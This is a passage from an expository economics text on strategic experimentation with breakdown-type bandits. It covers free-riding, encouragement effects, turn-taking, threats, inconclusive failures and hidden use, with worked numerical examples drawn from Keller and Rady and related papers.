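Suppose two users who believe an option is bad with probability 0.40 could have a free test whose result both would see. The test gives a warning for 56% of bad options and 46% of good ones, so a warning raises the belief to 0.45 and a clean result lowers it to 0.35. The two results are equally likely. A lone decision-maker would never be worse off with this test, because they could ignore it.

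The two users in the symmetric equilibrium would turn the test down. With it, their expected cost is 1.96 at a belief of 0.45 and 1.40 at 0.35, which averages 1.68, compared with 1.65 without it. Keller and Rady show that this holds for any signal that keeps the belief inside the partial-use region, because the cost curve bends upwards there, so the average of two points on it lies above the curve.

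Users are indifferent between the two options at all three beliefs, so the test doesn't improve a user's own decision and matters only because it changes what the other user does. The value of the information from a unit of the other user's activity equals the extra cost, which is 0.8 at a belief of 0.35 and 1.6 at 0.45. The test raises the other user's average share from 29% to 39%, but the share rises to 75% after a clean result, when the information is worth least, and falls to 3% after a warning, when it is worth most.

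The loss is small, about 1.6% of the expected cost, and a strong enough signal brings a gain. A test that moved the belief from 0.40 to either 0.30 or 0.50 would lower the expected cost from 1.65 to 1.60, and a test that showed for certain whether the option is bad would lower it to 0.80. A trial of one machine for one unit of time, in which nobody bears the loss from a breakdown, would lower the expected cost to 1.09. Even if the trial were so short that the belief fell only from 0.40 to 0.39 when no breakdown occurred, it would lower the expected cost to 1.61, because there is a 1.6% chance that a breakdown in the trial proves the option bad before either user has suffered one.

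Near the starting threshold, a vague signal can help too. At a belief of 0.45, a test that moves the belief to 0.42 or 0.48 reduces the expected cost from 1.96 to 1.89. The users were hardly trying the option anyway, so they lose little from a warning, and a clean result leads them to start using it.

According to Keller and Rady, users who learn from breakthroughs would accept a small signal anywhere in the region where they experiment. Their use declines gradually towards the cutoff, so a little bad news near it reduces the others' use only slightly.

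### Could users do better by reacting to one another?

All these results assume that choices depend only on the current belief. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) drops this assumption and lets users respond to what others did earlier. In the best arrangements, users are deterred from switching to the safe option too soon by the threat that everyone else will then switch too.

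When two users hold a belief of 0.49, a planner would have both take the risk. If one stops, the other stops too. The first would not resume alone, because a lone user at 0.49 prefers the safe option, so stopping ends the experiment. Each user therefore faces an expected cost of 1.96 if both continue and 2 if both stop, and continuing is better.

The threat is also believable a moment later. If no breakdown occurs, the belief falls only slightly and stays above 0.40, so playing safe is still a sensible reply to another player who does the same. If a breakdown occurs, everyone wants the safe option anyway.

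With conclusive breakthroughs, the threat fails after a success, which is when it matters, because everybody then wants to use the risky option forever and nobody would carry out the punishment. Users who react to one another can keep experimenting at full speed, but they still stop at the lone user's cutoff.

Efficiency is a conjecture for breakdowns. Hörner and Skrzypacz stated it as a result in their 2016 survey, citing an earlier paper by the same three economists, but the later paper's proofs cover only models in which sudden news is good. Hörner and colleagues also expect efficiency when sudden news is bad, based on the argument about the threat.

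Laboratory evidence suggests that people may not coordinate so well. In *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021), subjects played the breakthrough game and behaved in ways consistent with strategic free-riding. They switched often between the options rather than following the simple cutoff rule of the best equilibrium, and at times a lone pioneer took the risk while the others watched. The experiment used breakthroughs, so it did not test whether people give up on a technology that nobody will try first. But the lone pioneers give reason to doubt that real users would all take the same small share of the risk, as the symmetric equilibrium requires.

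## Who takes the risk when users do not act alike?

In the symmetric equilibrium, two airlines with a belief of 0.40 would each fly the new aircraft on 29% of their routes. A simpler arrangement is for one airline to fly it on every route while the other waits. Keller and Rady show that the breakdown model also has equilibria like this, in which each user puts either all or none of its resources into the risky option at any given belief.

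### One user at a time

At beliefs up to 0.33, both users take the risk, as they do in every Markov perfect equilibrium of the running example. Above 0.33, each prefers to watch if the partner is fully in, but takes the risk alone if the partner stays out and the expected cost of going alone is below 2. Exactly one user therefore takes the risk, until the belief is so pessimistic that neither will.

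The pair's average cost gives the belief at which that happens. One unit of risky use adds 8p − 2 to the pair's costs, or 4p − 1 per user, and both users learn from it. If V(p) is the average expected cost per user, then

V(p) = 2 + (4p − 1) − [p(1 − p)V′(p) − p(2 − V(p))],

where the part in square brackets is the learning gain. The solution that joins the full-use region at p = 1/3 is

V(p) = 1 + 2.5p − 0.375(1 − p)²/p.

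It reaches the safe cost of 2 at p ≈ 0.483. Above that belief, both users stay with the safe option. The symmetric pair stops at about 0.456 and a planner at 0.50.

The average cost depends only on total use, not on which user takes the risk, so the pair can divide that use in many ways without changing the average cost or the starting point of 0.483.

### How the users divide the work

Suppose user B does as much of the testing as B is willing to do. As the belief rises from 0.33, B's expected cost of testing alone also rises, reaching 2 at a belief of about 0.436. Above that, B would rather stay safe, so user A must do the testing between 0.436 and 0.483.

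If the pair starts at a belief of 0.48, A takes the risk alone for about 0.18 units of time. If there is no breakdown, the belief falls to 0.436, A stops, and B takes the risk alone for about 0.44 units of time. If there is still no breakdown, the belief reaches 0.33 and A joins in again. A therefore does not have a single cutoff below which it always takes the risk, and Keller and Rady note that no equilibrium exists in which every user has one.

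Whose turn it is to test depends only on the belief. If A refuses to test at 0.45, no news arrives, so the belief stays at 0.45 and it is still A's turn. B will not test instead, because B would lose about 2.08 by testing alone from there. A must therefore either test or leave the option untested forever.

The users can also swap more often. Suppose A tests from 0.483 down to about 0.453, B from there to 0.38, and A again from 0.38 to 0.33. At a belief of 0.40, A's expected cost is then 1.69 and B's is 1.64, compared with 1.55 and 1.78 under the single swap. The average is 1.66 in both cases. The only restriction on such schedules is that once a user's cost has risen to 2, that user stays safe at all more pessimistic beliefs, and the other continues alone until their own cost is also 2.

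### Why the volunteer comes out ahead

With a single swap, A does better than B at a belief of 0.45. A's expected cost is 1.75, while B's is 2, the same as if nobody ever tried the option. This happens even though A tests when the option looks most dangerous and the extra cost is highest, between 1.5 and 1.9 per unit of time, while B watches and takes over only when the option looks safer.

A's test has two possible results for B:

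- If the option breaks down, B stays with the safe option and pays 2 per unit of time.
- If it does not, the belief falls to 0.436 and B begins testing. B is indifferent about starting there, so the expected cost is again 2.

B loses 2 on average either way, so A's information is worth nothing to B. Even after a clean result from A, B still has to run a longer test. The information would be valuable if A's test were enough to clear the technology for B. If A's test goes well, the chance of a breakdown during B's test is about 15%, compared with about 8% during A's.

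A gains from going first because B tests next. When B takes over, A's expected cost has fallen to 1.64, since A can now watch at no cost until the belief reaches 0.33. This makes A willing to go first at beliefs where a lone user would refuse. Keller and Rady show that this encouragement effect appears in every equilibrium in which users are fully in or fully out, with any number of users.

The result reverses when users learn from breakthroughs. Users then grow more pessimistic while nothing happens, so the testing at pessimistic beliefs comes last, just before everyone gives up. A user who watches at that stage benefits from any success and has no later test to carry out. Hoelzemann and Klein point out that the watcher therefore does better than the pioneer. This advantage also prevents the two from keeping their roles throughout. A user with better prospects would be more willing to take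 the risk, so the watcher would want to start testing at beliefs where the pioneer had already stopped.

### Is it better to take turns?

The table compares the expected cost per user in the symmetric equilibrium with the cost when two users take turns. In the columns for A and B, the users swap only once.

| Belief p | A (goes first) | B (takes over) | Average, taking turns | Symmetric equilibrium | Planner |
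|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.40 | 1.55 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| 0.45 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 0.48 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.92 |

The symmetric equilibrium has lower costs between 0.33 and about 0.406, and taking turns has lower costs from there to 0.483. Keller and Rady prove that, for any number of users, symmetric play just above the full-use limit has lower costs than any equilibrium in which users are fully in or fully out.

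Total use explains the difference. At a belief just above 0.33, an extra unit of risky use brings the pair a loss of about 0.67 and gives each user a learning gain of about 0.67. The pair's total gain is twice its loss, so more use is better, and the symmetric pair provides nearly two units while the pair taking turns provides only one. At more pessimistic beliefs, the symmetric users cut back because each can leave the risky use to the other. By 0.45, their combined use is about 5% of one user's activity. From that belief, the symmetric pair needs about 1.3 units of time without a breakdown to reach full use, and a pair taking turns needs about 0.5.

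Taking turns saves up to 0.10 per user, while symmetric play saves less than 0.03 where it is better. But these are averages, and the users' interests can conflict. At 0.45, B's cost is 2.00 with a single swap and would be 1.96 under symmetric play, so B would prefer turn-taking only if the users swapped often enough to share the savings.

With three or more users, sharing the work evenly also lowers the average cost and lets testing start at more pessimistic beliefs. Suppose there are three. All of them take the risk at beliefs up to 0.31, then two at a time, then one at a time. Someone with more to gain from the later stages will volunteer at a more pessimistic belief, so the starting point depends on who has done the work at lower beliefs. Keller and Rady show that the lowest possible average cost is the one the users would have if they split each stage's work equally, which they can approach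 by swapping roles more and more often. Their formula gives these starting points for the running example:

| Users | Symmetric equilibrium | Taking turns, work shared evenly | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Five users who rotate can begin testing at a belief of 0.59, where a group of any size would never start if its members all acted alike. Each member does about a fifth of the work, and nobody else will cover a missed turn. The group still tests less than a planner would choose.

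In the breakthrough model, Keller and colleagues found that taking turns gives a higher average payoff than symmetric play wherever symmetric users would divide their activity between the two options. In the gains version of the running example, two users who believe the risky option is bad with probability 0.80 expect to earn 2.15 each in the symmetric equilibrium, 2.23 on average if they take turns, and 2.31 under a planner.

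The two models differ in where users end up if nothing happens. With breakthroughs, they drift towards giving up. Near that point, symmetric use falls almost to zero, while turn-taking keeps one user fully active. This also benefits all users who start out more optimistic, since they may later reach that point. With breakdowns, users drift towards full use, where all equilibria coincide. Symmetric play does better at beliefs slightly more pessimistic than those in that region, and turn-taking does better only when users are still more pessimistic.

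Keller and Rady (2010) found a stronger result for inconclusive breakthroughs. Taking turns in the final stage before everyone stops can make every user better off than symmetric play.

### Can threats do better?

In these equilibria, the only penalty for skipping a turn or reducing one's share is that information arrives more slowly. Hörner and colleagues study threats of a further penalty and ask what users can achieve as the time between decisions shrinks towards zero.

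Their equilibria have two states. In the normal state, everyone takes the risk over as wide a range of beliefs as possible. If one user deviates, everyone moves to a punishment state and takes the risk only when very optimistic. A random draw that all users can see determines when they return to normal. All users, including the one who deviated, follow the same rule at every moment. The economists prove that no more elaborate arrangement could achieve a higher average payoff.

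How much this achieves depends on the kind of news:

- If part of the news arrives as continuous fluctuations in returns, users can get as close as they like to the planner's result. In an example with five users, the planner gives up when the probability that the option is bad reaches 0.73, and the symmetric equilibrium gives up at 0.60.
- If news arrives only as occasional successes, full efficiency is possible only when a success is weak evidence. A success at the planner's stopping point must leave users too pessimistic to continue alone. Otherwise, the user who deviated would carry on regardless of what the others did, and the threat would lose force.

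The economists say they left breakdowns out of these theorems because the cost functions have no simple formula when good options can fail too. The form of those functions then depends on how many breakdowns it would take to end all use.

In their concluding comments, they argue only that, near the planner's cutoff, the threat to use the safe option forever is credible whether or not a failure occurs. From this they "conjecture that asymptotic efficiency also obtains in this framework", meaning efficiency as the time between decisions shrinks.

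If they are right, two users at a belief of 0.45 could each reduce their expected cost to the planner's 1.80, compared with 1.87 from taking turns and 1.96 in the symmetric equilibrium. The argument covers beliefs near the planner's cutoff, and a proof would also have to cover more optimistic ones. At 0.38, for example, a lone user would take the risk, so nobody would believe a threat to stay safe forever. The users would need a milder punishment that still deterred free-riding. One probably exists, since the expected cost at 0.38 is 1.90 for a lone user and 1.52 for each user in a cooperating pair.

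Another problem with the threat is that stopping hurts the user who punishes as well as the one who deviated. Two airlines that could talk to each other might well forgive the lapse and start again, and if both expected that, the threat would not deter either of them.

### What people do in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment with breakthroughs allows a comparison of threats and turn-taking. One hundred participants in Sydney played in groups of two or three. In some groups, everyone's risky option had the same quality, so members could learn from one another. In the control groups, the quality of each member's option was independent, so the others' results were irrelevant.

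In the best equilibrium with threats, people who can learn from each other use the same cutoff as someone playing alone, but participants did not do this. In pairs who could learn from each other, exactly one person was taking the risk for 63% of the time before the first success, compared with 20% in the control pairs. Players in the learning pairs switched options about three times per game, and those in the control pairs less than once. Only 29% of the learning pairs' choices fitted a single cutoff, compared with 83% of the control pairs' choices. Hoelzemann and Klein conjecture that taking turns appealed to participants.

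The experiment provides little evidence about whether people would prefer turn-taking to equal shares, because participants had to choose one option or the other at each moment and could not divide their activity as the symmetric equilibrium requires. Participants also had little reason to look for the best equilibrium, which for a pair was worth less than 1% more than turn-taking.

No laboratory test of the breakdown model appears to have been published. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, review economic experiments on bandit problems and describe none in which people learn from costly failures. Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, reports a more recent experiment on teams whose members share rewards as well as information.

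An experiment with breakdowns could test whether people volunteer to try the unknown option at beliefs where they would refuse alone, and whether those who go first do better. Participants might also be more cautious than the model predicts, since Hudja and Woods report that people choosing alone between a known and an unknown option tend to explore less than theory predicts. With breakthroughs, such reluctance makes a person give up somewhat early, but with breakdowns it could mean that nobody ever tries the option.

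## What changes when good machines also fail sometimes?

The battery fires of 2013 could not show whether lithium-ion batteries were fit for airliners, because even a good battery sometimes overheats. The breakdown model allows for this by giving good options a positive failure rate, λ₀. A failure then doesn't prove that the option is bad, and users have to decide how many failures to tolerate.

If a good option in the running example fails at rate 0.1 instead of never, and nothing else changes, it costs 0.8 per unit of time. That is still well below the safe option's 2, and a bad option still costs 8. The myopic cutoff drops from 0.25 to (2 − 0.8)/(0.9 × 8), or about 0.17.

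### How far one failure moves the belief

Suppose the probability that an option is bad is 0.05. Out of 1,000 such options, 50 are bad and 950 are good on average. Over some short period, a bad option has a 1% chance of failing and a good one has a 0.1% chance, so the bad options produce 0.5 failures on average and the good ones 0.95. A user who has just seen a failure should therefore put the probability that the option is bad at 0.5/1.45, or about 0.34.

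In general, the new belief is the bad options' share of all failures:

p after a failure = λ₁p / (λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p)).

Each failure multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by λ₁/λ₀, which is 10 in the example. Use without a failure shrinks the odds exponentially at rate λ₁ − λ₀, which is 0.9 per unit of use, so about 2.6 units without a failure cancel one failure. Users become more pessimistic over time if failures come more often than about once every 2.6 units of use, and more optimistic if they come less often.

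A failure raises the belief that the machine is bad from 0.02 to 0.17, or from 0.05 to 0.34. At 0.17, the risky option's expected cost is 2.02 per unit of time, close enough to the safe cost that anyone who values learning will continue. At 0.34, the expected cost is about 3.3.

### Finding the cutoff

When one breakdown proved that a machine was bad, users knew they would respond by moving to the safe option and paying 2 per unit of time from then on. Now the cost of a failure depends on the belief it leads to. A failure would move a lone user's belief from 0.02 to 0.17, and they would keep using the risky option. Their expected cost from there depends on what they would do after a second failure, which would raise the belief to about 0.67. The exact cutoff has no formula because the expected cost at any belief depends on the expected cost at a more pessimistic one, and all of these costs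 depend on the cutoff itself.

A formula does exist for a lower bound. Keller and Rady consider a planner who has everyone use the risky option until its first failure and then stop for good, even though that failure proves nothing. The expected cost per user is

(rh/N + s) × [p × Nλ₁/(r + Nλ₁) + (1 − p) × Nλ₀/(r + Nλ₀)].

The second term in the brackets is new. It covers the cases in which a good option fails once and the group gives it up. With the example's numbers, the plan costs a lone user 0.91 + 4.09p and each member of a pair 1 + 3p. It beats the safe option up to a belief of

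(r + Nλ₁)(s − λ₀h) / ((rh + Ns)(λ₁ − λ₀)),

which is 0.27 for one user and 0.33 for two.

The true cutoff must be higher, because stopping after the first failure is wasteful when the option is almost certainly good. As p approaches zero, a pair following this plan would expect a cost of 1 each, compared with 0.8 from using the option forever. The waste matters little in the example because it arises only after a long period without failures, and users discount costs that far ahead. In the numerical solution, the cutoff rises by less than 0.001 for a lone user, and for a pair it rises to about 0.339.

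Keller and Rady prove that exactly one such cutoff exists without calculating it. They consider a group's expected cost when it starts exactly at a candidate cutoff. At the myopic cutoff, this cost is less than s, because the group can learn and switch. As the candidate approaches 1, the cost approaches that of an option known to be bad, which is more than s. The expected cost changes smoothly in between, so it must equal s somewhere. Any cutoff where it equals s gives the planner the lowest possible cost, and two different cutoffs cannot both do that.

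| Belief before a failure | Belief after it | Lone user | Pair acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | continues | continues |
| 0.02 | 0.17 | continues | continues |
| 0.04 | 0.29 | stops | continues |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | stops | stops |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | stops | stops |

A lone user keeps using the machine after a failure only if, just before it, they thought the probability that the machine was bad was about 0.035 or less. If that probability was below about 0.004, it would take three failures in quick succession to make them stop.

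### Giving up on a good option

Users who have started never abandon a good option when breakdowns are conclusive, but they can when good options also fail. A lone user who starts at 0.25 will stop after any failure during the first 2.5 units of time, and a good option has a 22% chance of failing in that time. Later failures can also end use if they come close together, so the user abandons about a quarter of good options in total. The mistake is permanent because the safe option produces no information that could correct it. A pair acting together is more willing to continue after a failure, and only 19% of good options fail during the period when a single failure would make the pair stop.

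Bad options cannot survive in the long run, since they keep failing at rate 1 and no user's confidence outlasts that.

These results assume that an option's quality never changes, so a record without failures stays informative. Khromenkova (2018), in *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, studied users whose option can switch between good and bad. If it switches quickly, old evidence soon becomes uninformative, and users act myopically, which is optimal. If it switches slowly, learning is worth some loss of immediate payoff, but users free-ride and experiment too little.

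### Which results survive

Two users who each care only about their own costs behave much as before, but at lower beliefs. The symmetric-equilibrium figures in the right-hand column come from solving Keller and Rady's equations numerically.

| Two users: highest belief for | Good option never fails | Good option fails at rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic use | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Full use in the symmetric equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.218 |
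| Use by a lone user | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| Some use in the symmetric equilibrium | 0.456 | 0.305 |
| Use under a planner | 0.500 | 0.339 |

There is still an encouragement effect, since a pair starts using the machine at beliefs up to 0.305 and a lone user only up to 0.267. The cost curve still has a kink where use begins, for the same reason as before. It also bends upwards just below that point, so the two users would still refuse some vague free signals.

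A failure can now reduce use without ending it. If both users are using the option fully, believing it is bad with probability 0.04, and one of them has a failure, that probability jumps to 0.29 and each cuts use to about 6% of the full level. If there are no more failures, they slowly return to full use. A planner would have kept both of them going.

Keller and Rady also prove that there is still exactly one symmetric equilibrium, but they need a new method. In the conclusive case, they started from the optimistic beliefs at which everyone uses the option and worked upwards. That fails here because the cost at an optimistic belief depends on the cost at the belief a failure would lead to. Instead, they guess the belief at which use begins and work downwards. A guess as low as the lone user's cutoff gives costs higher than a lone user's, and a guess as high as the planner's cutoff gives costs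 lower than the planner's, neither of which can happen in equilibrium. Some guess in between gives costs that stay within both limits all the way down to a belief of zero.

If two symmetric equilibria had different cost curves, the equilibrium conditions would contradict each other at the belief where the gap between the curves was widest. The curves must therefore be identical, so there is only one symmetric equilibrium.

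### Why unequal roles become hard

When users take turns, the one testing the machine and the one watching usually have different expected costs. With conclusive breakdowns, this was not a problem at optimistic beliefs. A failure sent everyone to the safe option at a cost of 2 each, so users had equal costs at any belief where they all used the risky machine full-time.

If good options can fail, a failure at a belief of 0.03 moves the pair to 0.24, where one of them has to test while the other watches. Their prospects after the failure are unequal, so their costs at 0.03 are unequal too. They will often hold beliefs this low, because the belief falls during a run without failures. Whoever expects to be the tester after the next failure has more reason to avoid it, so the roles at pessimistic beliefs affect behaviour at optimistic ones, which in turn affects how much each role is worth.

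The breakthrough model avoids this circularity. Users can take turns in the range of beliefs just before everyone gives up and still have equal prospects after any success, because a success makes them more optimistic and moves them out of that range. Keller and Rady (2010) used this to construct turn-taking equilibria for any number of users. They also found that users will keep testing at more pessimistic beliefs if the last one to test gets better prospects after a success. For breakdowns, they report that a similar numerical method works for two users, but they do not publish the details.

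### When the size of the loss matters

So far, every failure has been equally informative. Losses may vary in size, but by assumption they have the same distribution for good and bad options, so a small fire is as strong evidence as a large one.

Suppose instead that a failure is either severe, with a loss of 14, or mild, with a loss of 2. Half of a bad option's failures are severe, compared with one in ten of a good option's. If a user starts with a 0.05 probability that the option is bad, a mild failure raises it to 0.23 and a severe one raises it to 0.72. A user who only counted failures would raise it to 0.34 in both cases. A lone user who considered severity would continue after the mild failure and stop after the severe one.

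Depending on its severity, a failure can even be good news. If good options had mild failures more often than bad ones, a mild failure would be reassuring. Keller and Rady point out that their method of proof does not work in that case, because it relies on every failure moving the belief in the same direction.

The assumption also leaves out near misses, which do no damage but still provide information. In the conclusive case, suppose a bad option produces near misses at rate 1, as often as it breaks down, and a good one produces neither. A lone user then learns the truth twice as fast, and half the time from a harmless near miss. Their expected cost of trying the option falls from 5p to 4p, and their cutoff rises from 0.40 to 0.50. These figures are the same as for each member of a pair acting together, so near misses at this rate are worth as much to a lone user as a fully cooperative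 partner.

*Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) allows the size of gains and losses to be informative. In one example, the risky option occasionally produces a gain or loss of 5 or 10.

| Result | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Belief after it, starting at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Loss of 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Gain of 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
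| Gain of 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The moderate loss is good news and the largest gain is bad news, because extreme results are more likely to come from the bad option, so a big win could make users stop experimenting.

To solve such cases, Keller and Rady assume that users do not discount the future and that a little information keeps arriving whatever the users do. Each user then minimises the total extra cost they incur from not knowing the truth.

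In the conclusive example, at a belief of 0.40, a fully informed user has an expected cost of 0.8 per unit of time. Staying safe costs 1.2 more than that, and taking the risk costs 2.4 more. Suppose free information arrives as fast as it would from a user who gave the risky option 20% of their activity, and the other user gives it 80%. If the first user stays safe, they receive one unit of information per unit of time at an excess cost of 1.2. If they take the risk, they receive two units at an excess cost of 2.4, which is also 1.2 per unit. They are therefore indifferent, so both users giving 80% is an equilibrium.

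This calculation doesn't depend on whether the news is a severe failure, a mild one, a success or a gradual change in performance. Severity affects how fast users' belief changes, but at a given belief they act the same way whatever form the news takes, as long as the average costs are the same.

This strong result assumes that users do not discount the future. Such users do not mind when information arrives, so they gain nothing by bringing others in sooner, and the encouragement effect disappears. In the example, all use ends at a belief of 0.67 whether there are two users or a hundred. The method also requires users to adjust their behaviour gradually as the belief changes, which excludes turn-taking. Keller and Rady state that it fails if users discount, if there is no free information, or if the option's quality differs between users. How severity affects encouragement among impatient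 users therefore remains unsolved.

### Good and bad news together

Most technologies produce both failures and successes. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, study one decision-maker who may receive, at different rates, proof that an option is good or proof that it is bad. They find that the cutoff depends only on the faster of the two rates.

In the running example, proof that a bad option is bad arrives at rate 1. If proof that a good option is good also arrived, at any rate up to 1, a lone user's cutoff would stay at 0.40. A user who has just started at that belief will continue unless the option is proved bad, so proof that it is good would not change what they do. If proof that a good option is good arrived at rate 2, the cutoff would rise to 0.50. A user at the cutoff would then grow more pessimistic without news and soon stop, so proof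 that the option is good would change what they do, but proof that it is bad would not.

For two users, the slower kind of news does matter. If proof that an option is good arrived as fast as proof that it is bad, the belief would not change until proof arrived. A pioneer with a belief of 0.45 could not gradually persuade the other user to join before then, and after that the two would have nothing left to learn from each other. Neither would therefore start at a belief above 0.40, and the encouragement effect would disappear. The effect requires failures to arrive faster than successes, so that a period without either is good news.

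Lizzeri and colleagues also consider what happens if people can study an option without using it. If users of the safe option could learn about the risky one as fast as its users do, they would have no reason to accept extra risk to get information, and the cutoff would fall to the myopic 0.25. They would eventually learn the truth whichever option they used. In the breakdown setting, the ability to study without using is most valuable at a belief of 0.40, where a user without it is undecided between the two options.

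Khromenkova studies a group that learns from both good and bad news and decides by majority vote whether to keep trying a reform. The reform will benefit some members and harm others, and one member's result gives no information about another's. In her example, each of five voters gains 1 from the reform if they are a winner and loses 4 if they are a loser. If the group is optimistic enough at the start, an undecided voter supports the reform as long as their own chance of being a loser is at most 0.24. This limit rises to 0.50 once one other voter has turned out to be a loser, because the losers are then closer to a majority that would end the reform. If that voter has instead turned out to be a winner, the limit falls to 0.22, because the winners might soon make the reform permanent, so one voter's good news can end the experiment.

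The effect runs in the opposite direction to Keller and Rady's encouragement, but it comes from the voting rule and from differences in quality between members, so it does not show how independent users of one shared technology would respond to a mix of failures and successes. Research has so far covered only parts of that case. Hörner and colleagues combine gradual good and bad news with sudden successes, but not with sudden failures, and Renault and colleagues study successes that other users cannot see. No published model appears to combine sudden failures and sudden successes for users who discount the future, share one technology and choose for themselves.

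## What changes when users see each other's failures but not each other's use?

A hospital may hear that a new medical device has injured a patient without knowing how many other hospitals use the device. Similarly, getting caught for tax evasion is usually public, but the decision to evade is private. The models so far assumed that everyone sees both the failures and the amount of use. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) keeps the failures public, hides the use, and leaves the rest of the conclusive-breakdown model unchanged.

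A period without failures could then mean either that the risky option is good or that nobody is using it. Suppose users A and B both start with a belief of 0.38 that the risky option is bad. A uses the safe option for one unit of time and hears of no failure. A's belief would fall to 0.18 if A knew that B had used the risky option throughout, and would stay at 0.38 if A knew that B had not used it at all. Because A doesn't know what B did, the belief falls only to 0.34 in the equilibrium described below.

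### Why users wait and then switch fully

In the symmetric equilibrium, each user would start by giving the risky option 44% of their activity if use is visible. When use is hidden, no user wants to split their activity this way.

To see why, suppose A plans a short spell with the risky option followed by an equally short spell with the safe one. If A swaps the two spells, the total amount of use by the end is the same, and so is what A will have learned. But A incurs the extra cost of the risky option, 1.04 per unit of time at a belief of 0.38, slightly later, and can skip the risky spell if B has a breakdown during the safe one. The swapped plan therefore has a lower cost. Dividing one's activity amounts to switching very rapidly between the two options, so the same argument rules it out.

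Bonatti and Hörner prove that, whatever the other users do, every best reply is to stay with the safe option up to some moment, then use the risky option fully until somebody has a breakdown. The argument concerns only the order of the safe and risky spells. It does not cover waiting longer in total, which delays when the user learns whether the risky option is good.

If use were visible, the swap would not always be worthwhile, because an early test that produced no failure would make B more confident and lead B to start sooner, which benefits A. When use is hidden, a test affects B only if it fails.

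A test still changes A's own belief. If A is undecided and tries the option a little more than planned without a breakdown, A becomes more optimistic and then strictly prefers to continue. Bonatti and Hörner describe this as experimentation breeding experimentation.

### Why the best replies never meet

The remaining decision is when to start. A user whose own belief is below 0.33 uses the risky option fully even if the other user does too, and a user whose belief is above 0.40 never starts. Between these two thresholds, the best starting time depends on when the other user starts.

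At an initial belief of 0.38, A's best reply to B is as follows:

- If B starts before time 1.42, A should start 0.20 units of time after B. One user's failure-free use takes that long to lower the belief from 0.38 to 0.33.
- If B starts after time 1.42, A should start at once, because waiting for B's information would take too long.
- If B starts at exactly 1.42, both replies are equally good.

No pair of starting times satisfies both users. Suppose A is to start at once and B at 0.20. B is content with this plan, but A is not, because B will start at 0.20 if there has been no failure, whether or not A has been testing. A can secretly stay safe, let B go first, and join at 0.41, which lowers A's expected cost from 1.65 to 1.59. If B expected this, B would want to wait until 0.61, and A would then want to wait longer still. Eventually one would plan to wait beyond 1.42, the other would prefer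 to start at once, and the cycle would begin again.

Taking turns works when use is visible because a partner who sees a user skip a turn keeps waiting. When use is hidden and A skips a turn, B sees no failure and wrongly concludes that A tested without one. A promise alone would not help, since a user who meant to free-ride would also promise to test.

### Picking a starting time at random

In equilibrium, each user's starting time must be unpredictable to the others. Bonatti and Hörner show that the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium for any number of users, and that for initial beliefs between the two limits, each user picks a starting time at random. This is the only equilibrium when there are two users, but they leave open whether asymmetric ones exist when there are more.

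Their formulas become simple for two users in the running example. Let

A = 1/(1 − 1.5p/(1 − p)),

where p is the initial belief. The probability that a user has started by time t is

F(t) = (2eᵗ − 1)/(A − 1),

until time ln(A/4), when everyone who has not yet started does so. At p = 0.38, the constant A is 12.4. Each user therefore starts at once with probability 1/11.4, or about 9%. The last possible starting time is ln 3.1, or about 1.13, and about 54% of users wait until then. The other 37% start at some time in between.

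These probabilities leave each user indifferent between all starting times. A user who starts at once pays nothing if the risky option is good and expects to pay 4.74 if it is bad. A user who waits until 1.13 expects to pay 1.35 if it is good, because the safe option costs money while they wait, but only 2.53 if it is bad, because the other user may have had a breakdown by then. Since the risky option is good with probability 0.62 and bad with probability 0.38, the expected payment is 1.80 in both cases.

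A user who is indifferent between starting times can still be unwilling to divide their activity. Suppose A gave the risky option 9% of their activity at first, raised this gradually to a third, and switched over fully at time 1.13. If A chose the right path for the gradual increase, B would receive as much information from A as before, but A's expected cost would be 1.84 instead of 1.80.

Users wait longer when they are more pessimistic. At an initial belief of 0.39, only about 4% start immediately, and the last possible starting time is 1.81.

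### The same silence, different beliefs

Because users start at different times, their beliefs come to differ, even though they began with the same belief and have heard the same public news.

| Time without a failure | Chance that a given user has started | Belief of a user who has not started before then | Belief of a user who started at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.37 | 0.26 |
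| 1 | 39% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1.13 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

A user who started immediately knows that the option has been used without failure for at least as long as they have used it. For a user who has been waiting, the absence of failures might only mean that the other user has been waiting too. After time 1.13, each knows that the other is using the option, but not when the other began, so neither knows what the other believes.

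A waiting user learns even less from seeing no breakdown than the probabilities of starting suggest. There is a 39% chance that the other user planned to start by time 1. But if the option is bad, an early starter would probably have had a breakdown by then, so the absence of one makes a late start more likely. Given a bad option and no breakdown by time 1, the chance that the other user has started is only 28%.

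The disagreement does little harm if one breakdown proves the option is bad, since every user's belief then goes to 1. It matters more when good options can also fail. Bonatti and Hörner do not solve that case, but they expect more disagreement there, because some users might return to the risky option after a breakdown while others stayed away. In the earlier example with a good option that fails at rate 0.1, a lone user continues after one failure if their belief was 0.02 but stops if it was 0.05. If all users stopped, no more news would arrive and their beliefs would remain different. A government that wanted to restart use with a subsidy would then find that some users needed a larger one than others.

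### What hidden use costs

At a belief of 0.38, the expected cost per user depends on the arrangement as follows:

| Arrangement | Expected cost per user |
|---|---|
| One user alone | 1.90 |
| Two users, hidden use | 1.80 |
| Two users, visible use (symmetric equilibrium) | 1.55 |
| Two users under a planner | 1.52 |

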